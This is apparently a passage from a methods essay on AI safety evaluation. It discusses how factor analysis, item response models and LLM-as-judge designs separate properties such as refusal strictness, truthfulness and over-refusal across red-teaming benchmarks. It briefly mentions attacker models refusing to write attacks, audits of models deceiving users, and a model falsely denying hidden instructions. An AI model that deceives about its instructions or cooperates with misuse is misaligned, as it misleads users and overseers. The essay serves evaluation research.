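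When an attacking model writes the messages, its own behavior becomes a source of method variance that fixed benchmarks don't have. *ADVERSA* (2026), which describes a tool built around such an attacker, reports that the attacker sometimes refuses to write an attack. The turn is then lost, and the target looks more resistant than it is. The attacker may also drift from its goal in long conversations. If these failures happen more often with some targets than with others, they will affect the rankings on every property that the attacker tests.

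Adaptive attacks can also succeed too often to be useful for comparing models. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026), attack success rates after five rounds reached 99.5% for Qwen3-32B, 98.9% for Qwen3-8B and 98.3% for domyn-small-9B. Differences that small leave little to correlate, so an evaluator would do better to use the success rate after fewer rounds or a measure of failure severity. Correlations from fixed benchmarks can't replace a matrix of adaptive scores, which someone would have to collect.

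### Similar prompts and similar scores

Comparing the prompts themselves would take much less computation, since it doesn't require running the models being tested. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) did this for five safety datasets in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*. They used an embedding model, which turns each prompt into a list of numbers so that prompts with similar meanings are close together. They then reduced each list to two numbers, which placed the prompts on a map, and used an algorithm to divide the map into clusters.

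To judge the clusters, they calculated a silhouette score. For one prompt it is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to other prompts in its own cluster and b is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The average score was 0.47. A prompt with that score is about 1.9 times as far from the neighboring cluster as from its own, so the clusters are distinct but not sharply so.

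Bennion and colleagues settled on six clusters, with subjects such as hate, self-harm, weapons and privacy. The datasets covered these subjects unevenly. For example, GretelAI had many prompts about privacy, and WildGuardMix had many about self-harm. The typical prompt in those two datasets was over 700 characters long, compared with 55 to 136 in the other three, so differences in length or style may explain some of the apparent difference in subject.

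The "orthogonality" in the title refers to the meaning of the prompts. No model answered them, so the study can't show whether the datasets would rank models differently. HarmBench's requests about cybercrime and chemical weapons would be far apart on a map of prompt meanings, yet Stewart and colleagues found that models' resistance to different kinds of harmful request, excluding copyright, often correlated at 0.65 to 0.85.

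Prompts that are close together can also produce opposite rankings. "How do I get the staff-room door open without the code?" and "How do I get the staff-room door open with the code?" differ by a few letters. A chatbot that refuses to answer either question passes the first as a safety probe and fails the second as an over-refusal probe. A map of prompts can show which subjects a probe set has missed, but evaluators need the chatbots' answers to tell whether two scores measure different things.

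## Finding how many separate dimensions the scores contain

Eight benchmarks give 28 pairwise correlations and 46 tests give 1,035, which is too many to interpret one at a time. Factor analysis condenses them into a small number of latent factors (unobserved dimensions along which the tested systems differ) that would produce roughly the same correlations. If one factor accounts for a tester's safety and reliability scores, reporting both adds little. If accounting for them takes two factors, the tester has some reason to report two numbers, though those factors may not be safety and reliability.

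### How factor analysis works

Suppose an evaluator has four scores for each of several library chatbots: how often it refuses requests about weapons, how often it refuses requests about self-harm, how often it gives the right opening hours, and how often it sends people to the right shelf. The two refusal scores correlate at 0.64, and so do the two accuracy scores. Each refusal score correlates with each accuracy score at 0.13.

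If one factor drove all four scores, the correlation between any two scores would be the product of their loadings (λ). The correlation within the refusal pair times the correlation within the accuracy pair would then equal λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄. The correlation of weapons with hours times the correlation of self-harm with shelves would equal the same product. But the first result is 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41 and the second is 0.13 × 0.13 = 0.02, so one factor can't produce this table.

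Two factors can produce high correlations within each pair of scores and low correlations between the pairs. If the two refusal scores load at 0.8 on one factor, the two accuracy scores load at 0.8 on another, and the factors correlate at 0.2, then the correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 within each pair and 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.13 between scores from different pairs. The factors explain 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in each score. The remaining 36% is noise or variation specific to that score.

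Real tables never fit this neatly, and adding a factor always improves the fit, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop. In parallel analysis, one common rule, the analyst keeps only the factors that are larger than those found in random data with the same number of systems and scores. This matters because chance can produce large factors in a small panel. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited agent-safety benchmarks with a panel of 18 models. The largest component accounted for 40.8% of the variance in rankings, but no factors passed parallel analysis.

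The analyst has to name each factor by looking at which scores load on it, and it is easy to choose the wrong name. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in a large set of benchmark results seemed to be a stand-in for model size, so calling it "reasoning" would have been misleading.

### The two-parameter item response model

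A pass rate counts every probe equally, but some probes separate safer chatbots from less safe ones much better than others. The two-parameter item response model allows for this. The probability that a system passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This is the formula from Desai and colleagues' item analysis with one more parameter, the item's discrimination a, which determines how quickly the chance of passing rises with the hidden trait θ. As before, b is the item's difficulty.

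For example, two probes might have the same difficulty, b = 1, and two chatbots might have θ = 0 and θ = 2. If the caretaker story has a discrimination of 2, the weaker chatbot keeps the door code secret 12% of the time and the stronger one 88% of the time. If the request for a French translation has a discrimination of 0.5, they keep it secret 38% and 62% of the time. Leaking the code to the caretaker story therefore lowers the estimate of θ more than leaking it to the translation request.

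Estimating each item's discrimination takes a lot of data. Human tests often have thousands of test-takers, while AI benchmarks have many items and few models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution that AI benchmark data often differs from the human data the standard methods were designed for.

### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

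Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. Dropping items that couldn't separate any models left 5,067. They asked each question once, at temperature 0, and graded the answers with the judge each benchmark's builders prescribed.

They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight θs, and then ran a factor analysis on those θs. The factor analysis covers 134 models because the others were missing a valid verdict on at least one item.

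To check the discrimination estimates, the researchers split the models into two halves and fitted each half separately. The 25 HarmBench items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 38% of it in the other. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates toward typical values raised this to 76%.

| Factors | Variance explained | Fit (CFI; 0.95 or more is conventionally acceptable) |
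|---|---|---|
| One | 47% | Poor on another index |
| Two | 69% | 0.88 |
| Three | 77% | 0.97 |

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten capability benchmarks. Safety scores seem much less one-dimensional.

It is less clear whether there are two factors or three. One version of parallel analysis keeps three and another keeps two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted models with one to four dimensions directly to the items. Adding a second dimension raised the log-likelihood of the predictions for unseen models by 14,718, adding a third raised it by a further 6,794, and adding a fourth by a further 2,286. BIC, which penalizes extra parameters, was best with two dimensions. The researchers treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion and use three to describe the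 results.

They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness has almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) but a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm.

Refusal strictness has the clearest pattern. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard, which gives higher scores for answering harmless requests that look harmful, correlates with them at −0.67 and −0.77. This fits Desai and colleagues' finding that refusal and over-refusal benchmarks rank models in roughly opposite orders.

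The three benchmarks' average correlation with each other is −0.18, so their scores partly cancel out in a plain average. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard raises the average correlation to 0.78, and 25 well-chosen items can then reproduce the models' ranking on the combined score at 0.96 instead of 0.79. But the reversed average rises when a model refuses harmless requests. It is therefore a good measure of strictness, but the model with the highest score would probably be a poor choice for a buyer.

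### Three factors and three kinds of judge

The names look less secure next to the study's own description of the benchmarks.

| Factor | Benchmark | What it tests, according to the study | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Harm refusal | Language model |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Harm refusal | Fine-tuned language model |
| Refusal strictness | Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Harm refusal | Language model |
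| Refusal strictness, reversed | OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Trained similarity scorer |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Harm refusal | Trained classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Harm refusal | String matching |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String matching |

Two of the five harm-refusal benchmarks are in the wrong group. Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model should refuse, but it is grouped with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. AdvBench also consists of harmful requests, but it is in the "contextual harm" group, and that name fits only the other benchmark there.

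The kinds of judge match the groups of benchmarks exactly. Language models grade all four benchmarks in one group, smaller trained scorers grade both in another, and string matching grades both in the last. If these judges were assigned to the eight benchmarks at random, the chance of such a match would be 1 in 210. That figure overstates how surprising the match is, because the judges were sorted into three kinds after the factors were known, and SORRY-Bench's fine-tuned judge could arguably count as a trained scorer. Still, property and method are confounded here, which is the problem Campbell and Fiske warned about.

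String matching could create a factor. A rule that looks for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that" will miss a refusal in unusual words. Models that refuse in their own style would then score badly on both AdvBench and Health-ORSC, regardless of how they interpreted the requests' context. A shared judge could also produce the negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard. If a language-model judge tends to classify a particular model's answers as refusals, that model's HarmBench score goes up and its OR-Bench-Hard score goes down.

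Regrading the stored answers with different judges would directly test whether the judge explains Do-Not-Answer's odd position. If Do-Not-Answer moved to the refusal strictness dimension when a language model graded it, the judge would be the likely reason. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report no such test. Their item-level analysis uses the same verdicts, so it can't settle the question.

Refusal strictness is probably least affected by this problem. HarmBench uses a general-purpose language model as its judge and SORRY-Bench uses a specially trained one, yet the two benchmarks agree closely. The evidence for "contextual harm" is weakest because it comes from two benchmarks that correlate at 0.58 and share a crude judge.

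Outside evidence gives some support for treating truthfulness as a separate dimension. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 5,055 models' answers to 858 questions from six mostly capability-focused benchmarks. TruthfulQA's questions loaded most strongly on a factor of their own, separate from mathematical problem-solving. But those questions all come from one benchmark, so the factor could reflect TruthfulQA's format as well as its subject. The result also doesn't explain why Do-Not-Answer should belong to the same factor.

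The near-zero correlation between the refusal strictness and truthfulness factors also needs careful interpretation, because the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark and TruthfulQA correlate at −0.56. If each benchmark measured only its own factor, and the factors were unrelated, that correlation would be about zero, so at least one benchmark must also measure something else. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the factor names "summaries of loading patterns, not necessarily validated constructs", which seems right.

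### Inside HarmBench

Giving each model one θ for HarmBench assumes that HarmBench measures one thing. Spagliardi and colleagues made the same assumption when they shortened safety benchmarks. Stewart and colleagues tested this assumption on their 81 models, using results from the public leaderboard HELM Safety.

Stewart and colleagues started with four HELM datasets that might measure a general tendency to refuse harmful requests. Three were saturated, with average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. HarmBench's average was 0.67, which left enough variation among 398 items to analyze. Two language models had graded every answer on a five-point scale, and they counted an answer as a pass only if both models gave it full marks.

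The researchers hid 20% of the answers, fitted various models to the rest, and predicted the hidden ones. They repeated this with five random splits. Their main measure was log-loss (lower is better), the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gave to the actual answer. The last column of the table converts each log-loss back into a typical probability, e^(−log-loss).

| Model of the answers | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
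|---|---|---|
| 67% chance of passing every time | 0.63 | 53% |
| One dimension, two parameters per item | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, one parameter per item | 0.330 | 72% |
| One dimension, three parameters per item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten dimensions with no fixed grouping | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Three dimensions, by type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions, by harm domain | 0.255 | 77% |

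The two-parameter model's 0.470 makes one dimension look worse than it is. That model includes the one-parameter model as a special case, so it should have done at least about as well. It did far worse, which suggests a problem with the fitting. The three-parameter model, which adds a minimum chance of passing (perhaps because judges are sometimes lenient), is a fairer comparison. Its 0.322 is still worse than 0.258, and it does worse in every split.

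So one dimension isn't enough, but separating the three types of request raises the typical probability only modestly, from 72% to 77%. A single HarmBench score still predicts a good deal about how a model will answer.

The three- and seven-dimension models are nearly tied, so these results can't establish how many dimensions there are. Their log-losses differ by 0.003, while each varies by about 0.006 from split to split. The two groupings also divide the same items differently. Grouping by request type puts a blunt question about making a poison with a blunt request for a harassing message, and separates it from a poison question inside a long story. Grouping by domain puts the two poison questions together. Both groupings predict the answers about equally well, so good prediction doesn't show that a grouping matches real, separate tendencies in the models.

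Stewart and colleagues prefer the three-dimension model because it has 1,039 fitted parameters, compared with 1,363 for the seven-dimension model. Having fewer parameters is a sensible reason for a tester to publish three scores instead of seven, but it isn't evidence that AI models have exactly three dispositions.

Both groupings also put the same 100 copyright requests in a separate group, which probably accounts for much of their advantage over one dimension. When the researchers removed these requests and reran the two-parameter models, the one-dimensional model reached 0.293 and the two-dimensional model, which separates direct requests from requests inside a scenario, reached 0.278. That separation still helped every time, but only slightly. This problem may barely affect the eight-benchmark study, since its version of HarmBench has 296 items and apparently omits the copyright requests.

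If HarmBench measured one tendency, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same θ should be equally likely to pass any given item. The researchers found 13 items where this wasn't so, but only one of them remained when they matched models separately within each type of request. A buyer looking at the single score could therefore mistake a difference in the mix of behaviors for a difference between the companies on particular questions. But matching within each type can also hide real differences between developers, and the comparison included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models.

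### Nine scores from one red-team platform

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform closer to the tools a buyer would encounter. The platform, from the group behind SSP-Bench, runs 46 tests through an automated red-teaming pipeline and reports nine scores, which it calls services. The scores cover hallucination, code security, safety alignment, over-refusal, fairness, privacy and three kinds of robustness. Each score is the plain average of its tests. The researchers ran the platform on 121 models and correlated the nine scores.

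| Pair of scores | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Resistance to altered prompts and to unusual writing styles | 0.75 |
| Hallucination and code security | 0.73 |
| Privacy and safety alignment | 0.38 |
| Safety alignment and over-refusal | −0.22 |
| Jailbreak robustness and over-refusal | −0.39 |

A higher over-refusal score means that a model refuses fewer harmless requests, so the correlation of −0.39 means that models with better resistance to jailbreaks tended to refuse more of them. The other studies found the same direction, but this correlation is much weaker than the −0.67 and −0.77 for OR-Bench-Hard. Its 95% interval runs from −0.54 to −0.20, which is probably too narrow if the calculation treated models from the same family as independent.

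The privacy score was only weakly correlated with the other eight scores. Ignoring signs, the correlations averaged 0.13, and six of them could easily have been due to chance. Deniz and colleagues conclude that privacy is largely a separate dimension that ordinary safety training doesn't address.

The explanation may be more complicated, because the privacy score averages separate tests whose results can differ. Two of these tests try to extract personal data. One prompts models for email addresses from the Enron corpus, and the other has them continue texts from the European Court of Human Rights. Across the 20 highest-ranked models, the published results of these two tests correlate at only about 0.14. The email results also affect the average much more because they vary more, with a standard deviation of about 29 points against 6 for the court texts.

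The platform's most striking privacy result, a 21.7-point drop in the privacy score between GPT-4o and GPT-5, comes almost entirely from the email test. The score on that test fell from about 96 to 10, which alone takes 21.6 points off an average of four tests. The other three barely changed. (The model listed as GPT-5 is GPT-5 mini, so this doesn't quite compare one flagship with the next.) Privacy may well be distinct from safety, but this score can't establish that, because an average of unrelated tests tends to correlate weakly with everything.

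The two scores closest to safety don't rise and fall together either. Jailbreak robustness measures refusal under attack. Safety alignment mostly covers plain harmful requests, but it also includes the two output filters that distorted the older safety score in the SSP-Bench comparison. Across the same 20 models, the two scores correlate at about −0.56. Without the five Qwen models, which resist nearly every jailbreak and do badly on the filters, the correlation is about 0.05. Most of the remaining models score above 93 on safety alignment, which leaves little variation to correlate. Even so, the two scores don't provide the convergent evidence one might expect from two safety scores on the same platform.

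The nine scores clearly don't reduce to one, because changing their weights can greatly change a model's rank. Deniz and colleagues reranked the top 15 models with weights for six uses, such as healthcare and writing code. GPT-4o ranked first with the weights for research and fourteenth with those for a coding assistant.

They also regraded the tests with a second general-purpose judge, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.985 when all nine services were pooled. But some services have much higher averages than others under any judge, which raises the correlation even if the judges disagree about which models are better within a service.

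### Looking for the four properties

None of these studies was designed to find reliability, transparency, safety and impact. Factor analysis can reveal only dimensions that the tests cover and on which the models differ. Since reliability is an index, a reliability score could still be useful even if the analysis found no "reliability factor".

The evidence is mixed on the working hypothesis that safety scores have a common cause. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores agree, as the hypothesis predicts, and scores for most kinds of harmful request within HarmBench correlate. Copyright requests fit less well, and Do-Not-Answer doesn't seem to fit at all, though a faulty judge could explain that. The scores do seem to reflect a general readiness to refuse, which is the closest thing to a safety dimension that these studies found. But a chatbot that refused every request would score highest on it.

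This is a problem for reliability scores built from red-team material. A tester whose "reliability" probes are mostly harmless questions that look dangerous may measure refusal strictness twice, in opposite directions. Ordinary tasks would probably give a more distinct score. Hallucination and code security scores are both higher for correct work, and their correlation of 0.73 suggests that they measure something in common, though it may be general ability.

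Consistency, another part of reliability, could hardly be measured because that requires several answers to the same prompt. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one answer to each item for their main analysis. Deniz and colleagues also ran each prompt once, except in a test that compares several answers with each other.

Truthfulness, as TruthfulQA measures it, is different from transparency. A model can answer questions about popular misconceptions correctly and still falsely deny having hidden instructions, which TruthfulQA wouldn't detect. To find out whether accurate self-description is a separate dimension, an evaluator would have to add several tests made up of questions about the system itself, with answers the evaluator can check.

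The scores don't include impact because the researchers graded only what the models wrote. If a language model had judged the likely damage, its guesses might have formed a clear factor, but that factor would have described patterns in the guesses rather than actual impact.

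## Separating the judge's influence from the property

The eight-benchmark study used a different kind of judge for each factor, so some of the apparent differences between properties may have been differences between judges. Conversely, using one language model to grade everything can make different properties look alike.

### How one judge ties scores together

A language model that grades the library chatbots on all four properties may show the halo effect, as Thorndike suspected people did when they rated teachers. Language models may also show it for another reason, which is that they write their grades one after another. A model that has just written "safety: 5" is probably more likely to write "reliability: 5" next.

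Refusals can also make the four scores rise together. If a chatbot tells the locked-out caretaker "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", it deserves credit for safety. But the judge may also raise its reliability score for following its instructions, its transparency score for admitting a limit, and its impact score because nobody got hurt. The most cautious chatbots would then lead on all four scores.

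Wording and length can also affect every grade. Feuer et al. found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that language-model judges gave more weight to style than to factual accuracy and safety.

### Five criteria with nearly the same ranking

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judge models compare chatbots' answers with those of a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The 500 questions came from Arena-Hard Auto, a general chatbot benchmark. Although the judges had instructions not to mix the criteria, the chatbots' rankings were almost identical for most pairs of criteria, with correlations above 0.93.

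A halo effect probably doesn't account for all of that. The panel ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and OPT-125M would do badly on nearly any criterion. The criteria also overlapped, since the instructions told judges that short answers usually score higher on both correctness and conciseness. Many of the questions may also have given the judges little to grade for safety. One judge, GPT-3.5, returned no usable safety verdict in 33% of cases, often writing "N/A".

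### An audit of twelve judges

Sunkavalli (2026) measured halo more directly in *LLM Judges as Raters*, an August 2026 audit with hypotheses and analyses fixed before data collection. Twelve models from four providers graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model graded every essay three times, each time grading all five of the exam's criteria in a single reply.

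Good writers tend to do well on every criterion, so correlated grades aren't evidence of halo by themselves. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a model that predicts each grade:

ln(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τ_k

Here P_k is the probability of grade k, θ is the essay's quality, α the judge's severity, δ the difficulty of the criterion, ρ an adjustment for the repeat, and τ_k the difficulty of the step up to grade k. The residual is the actual grade minus the predicted one, divided by the grade's expected spread. If a judge who grades an essay higher than the model predicts on one criterion tends to do so on the others, the judge's residuals correlate across criteria. A judge's residual halo is the average of these correlations over the ten pairs of criteria.

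It averaged 0.26 across the judges and ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Under the preregistered rule, the judges' average had to exceed that of trained human raters by more than 0.10, and it cleared that threshold by 0.016. But the humans had graded different essays, in English, on different criteria. Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges grade the same essays as the humans, on the same criteria, and analyzed both groups in one model.

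| Comparison | Judges' halo | Human raters' halo |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistered, on different essays | 0.15 to 0.49, mean 0.26 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one English set, 0.26 on the other |
| Matched, first English set | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Matched, second English set | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The result reversed with matched scoring, and no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the matched check was added only after the first result was known.

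The humans' grades were the same in both analyses, but their figures rose sharply in the second, probably because θ, the estimated quality of an essay, had changed. When the model contains only the human raters, their own impressions largely determine θ, which leaves little in the residuals. With 11 judges added, θ mostly reflects the judges' grades. A human who grades an essay higher than the judges do will then show halo, even if the human is right.

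The audit covered only essays, so applying its result to safety grades is an inference. It also measured differences between single essays, while a panel's scores are averages over many answers. Averaging mostly cancels a judge's bias toward a single answer, but not a consistent bias toward one chatbot. A tester therefore can't use the 0.26 to estimate how much a judge raises the correlation between safety and reliability scores.

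The audit also found large differences in severity. The judges' average grades spanned 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although their correlations with the human grades were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Constant severity doesn't affect correlations, but a new version of a judge may be more or less severe than the old one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the essays 133 points lower than version 4.5. Suppose a tester's judge is updated halfway through a panel, and all later scores drop by one standard deviation. If each property's scores had a variance of 1, the drop adds 0.25 to that variance and 0.25 to the covariance between properties, so two unrelated properties will correlate at 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20. To avoid this, the tester can store the answers and grade them all with one version of the judge.

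### One criterion per call, and one judge per property

The simplest remedy is to ask the judge about one criterion at a time. When Sunkavalli tried this with six of the cheaper judges on 125 essays, residual halo fell for five of the six judges, and the median dropped from 0.31 to 0.16.

Feuer and colleagues had less success when they graded correctness, conciseness and style separately. The scores changed a great deal, but the ranking of the chatbots stayed largely the same. The two results are compatible because separate calls stop one grade from influencing the next, but the judge still reads the same answer in the same style, and the chatbot's ability doesn't change. Neither experiment tested safety grades.

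A tester can use a different judge for each property so that no judge's favoritism affects two scores, but this can make the properties look more distinct than they are. In the invented library matrix, where the true correlation is 0.30, one shared method gave an estimate of 0.63 after correction for noise. With an independent method for each property, the estimate would be 0.12 / 0.75 = 0.16. This design would also confound property with judge, as in the eight-benchmark study.

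### Every judge on every property

It is better to have every judge grade every answer on every property. If safety and reliability grades correlate more closely when the same judge gives both than when two different judges do, the gap is evidence of a judge effect.

Anthropic already collects data like this with Petri, its automated auditing tool. A language model called the auditor plays out a scenario with the model under test, and judges score the transcript on dimensions such as deceiving users and cooperating with misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes 181 scenarios, each run by two auditors, for 362 transcripts per tested model. Three judges from different developers scored every transcript. Anthropic published average scores for each dimension but not the correlations between dimensions, which could be calculated from the same data.

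*Judge* here means a model and its instructions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten models on question-and-answer pairs. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and more detailed instructions lowered it by 28.9 points. Accuracy seldom changed much. A tester who changes the model and the instructions together won't know which caused a difference.

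The judge's influence can also vary by property. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), three judges scored transcripts for three kinds of bad behavior and for how realistic the scenario was. Their agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.63 to 0.75 for the behaviors but only −0.04 to 0.15 for realism. Part of this gap may arise because some judges score more harshly than others. In a trio with an alpha of 0.15 for realism, two judges still ranked the transcripts fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

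Some judges refuse to grade certain transcripts, which leaves missing scores. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of 893 audit transcripts, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9. Most of the transcripts that Opus 5 declined were about cyberattacks or about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If each judge's safety score averages only the transcripts it graded, the judges' scores cover different sets of probes. The tester can compare only the transcripts that every judge graded, but this removes much of the most dangerous material, so it may be better to use a judge that declines fewer transcripts.

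Once the grades are complete, the tester can apply Campbell and Fiske's rules with judges as the methods. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) shows what the results may look like, though for personality traits of simulated users. Of 360 tests, 99% met the first rule, that different methods should agree on the same trait, but only 68% met the first three rules together. On two further datasets, respectfulness passed every test, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity did worst, as might be expected of two such similar traits. A tester can therefore learn more from the results for each property than from the overall pass rate.

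### When two judges share an error

Crossing judges separates their influence from the property only if their errors differ. Deniz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.985 between two judges' scores on the aiXamine platform, but this doesn't rule out an error that both judges make.

Suppose each judge's score is the sum of the property, a bias both judges share, and the judge's own error, with variances v, b and e that add up to 1. The correlation between the judges is then v + b. A correlation of 0.985 fits v = 0.985 and b = 0, which would make both judges excellent. It fits v = 0.40 and b = 0.585 equally well, but then each judge's scores would correlate with the property at only √0.40 = 0.63. If the same bias affected two unrelated properties, their scores would correlate at 0.585 whether one judge graded both or each judge graded one, so the crossed design would show no judge effect.

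Judges share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three language-model judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. All five judges graded 5,003 items that people had already graded. When the decision model Jev was wrong with high confidence, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time. The expected rate would have been 50.3% if the errors had been independent. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels, although noise in those labels may explain part of this.

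Choosing judges from different developers should help, since Anand found that judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across model families as within them. But it isn't a complete solution, because the language models that repeated Jev's errors also came from different developers.

A tester can look for some shared biases by rewording the answers. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) had language models rewrite answers without changing their meaning, and measured how far the judges' scores moved. If both judges gave higher safety and reliability grades to politer versions of the library chatbots' answers, the tester would have found a shared bias. This method can find only the biases that the tester thinks to test for.

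### Human grades for part of the answers

Human graders can reveal biases that nobody anticipated. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used human ratings of 300 of the 2,500 responses as its main criterion because language-model judges may share biases.

For the library panel, the tester could draw 50 safety answers and 50 reliability answers at random from each of 20 chatbots, or 2,000 in total, for people to grade. For each chatbot, the tester then subtracts the human score from the judge's score on the same answers, once for safety and once for reliability. If the two differences correlate across the panel, the judge probably favors the same chatbots on both properties. Different people should grade the two properties, without seeing the judge's verdicts, because a person who graded both could let an overall impression of a chatbot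 affect both scores, which would also make the differences correlate.

A sample of human grades can also recalibrate the judge, although shifting all its scores equally won't change the correlations. Sunkavalli used 100 human-graded essays to adjust each judge's average, which reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160.

Statistics calculated from the judge's verdicts alone can't replace known answers for measuring the judge's error. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) constructed short science answers so that the correct verdict on every item of a ten-item checklist was known. As the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. KR-20, a common measure of how consistently checklist items rank the answers, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations with a fixed rate of judge error, changing only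 the set of answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

Comparing the verdicts with the known answers was much more informative. The judge accepted 10.4% of claims that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, and 5 of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. A tester could construct library answers in the same way and see which ones the judge gets wrong. Some would give the code 4417 in digits, some would spell it out and some would give an invented code.

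### A factor model with judge factors

With several judges and several properties, the tester can estimate both influences together. The model for a chatbot's score on property p from judge j is

y_pj = λ_pj T_p + μ_pj M_j + ε_pj

T_p is the chatbot's level on the property, M_j is the judge's favoritism toward that chatbot, and ε_pj is error. The loadings λ and μ are the strengths of the two influences, and each judge can have a different μ for each property. Psychologists call T_p a trait factor and M_j a method factor. The property factors may correlate with each other, and so may the judge factors, but the model assumes that favoritism is unrelated to the properties. That assumption fails if, for example, the judge prefers long answers and safer chatbots write longer ones.

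The model is identified if only one set of values can produce the observed correlations. We fix the variance of every factor at 1, since otherwise doubling a factor and halving its loadings would leave the correlations unchanged. We then check that there are at least as many correlations as unknowns. Two properties and two judges give 6 correlations, but the model has 10 unknowns: eight loadings, one correlation between the properties and one between the judges. Three properties and two judges give 15 correlations for 16 unknowns. Three of each give 36 correlations for 24 unknowns, which is why three of each is the usual minimum. Four properties and three judges give 66 correlations for 33 unknowns.

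Having enough correlations doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Suppose all the λs are equal and all the μs are equal. Let φ be the correlation between any two properties and r the correlation between any two judges' favoritism. The 66 correlations then take only three values:

- same property, different judges: λ² + rμ²
- different properties, same judge: φλ² + μ²
- different properties, different judges: φλ² + rμ²

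There are four unknowns and three equations. If we treat the methods in the library example as judges, its correlations fit both of these solutions, among others:

| | Judges' favoritism unrelated | Judges' favoritism correlated at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Property variance, λ² | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Judge variance, μ² | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Correlation between properties, φ | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Real loadings are never exactly equal, but when they are close, very different solutions fit almost equally well. The software adjusts its estimates step by step until no change improves the fit, and in this case it may never settle on an answer, or fail to converge. It may also settle on an impossible result, such as a negative variance or a correlation above 1. Both problems are worse in a small panel, such as 20 chatbots for a model with 33 unknowns, because sampling noise in the correlations can easily outweigh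 the slight differences that would identify the solution.

Researchers often assume that one judge's favoritism is unrelated to another's, which sets r to zero. This usually makes the model easier to fit, but shared errors like those that Rao and Callison-Burch found make the assumption doubtful. If r were really 0.2 in the library example, setting it to zero would give a correlation of 0.30 between properties when the true value was 0.10.

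If the tester has human grades for every chatbot, a better simplification is to treat those grades as the reference and include method factors only for the AI judges. If all the properties have equal loadings, φ is then the correlation between human-graded safety and judge-graded reliability divided by the correlation between human-graded and judge-graded reliability. The safety factor then represents whatever the human graders agreed to call safety, and the result holds only if the humans don't share the judges' biases.

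Even a model that fits well separates out only the judges' influence. Evaluators need a second set of probes from another source to also separate out the effects of the prompts and the attack technique.

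## Separating safety from general capability

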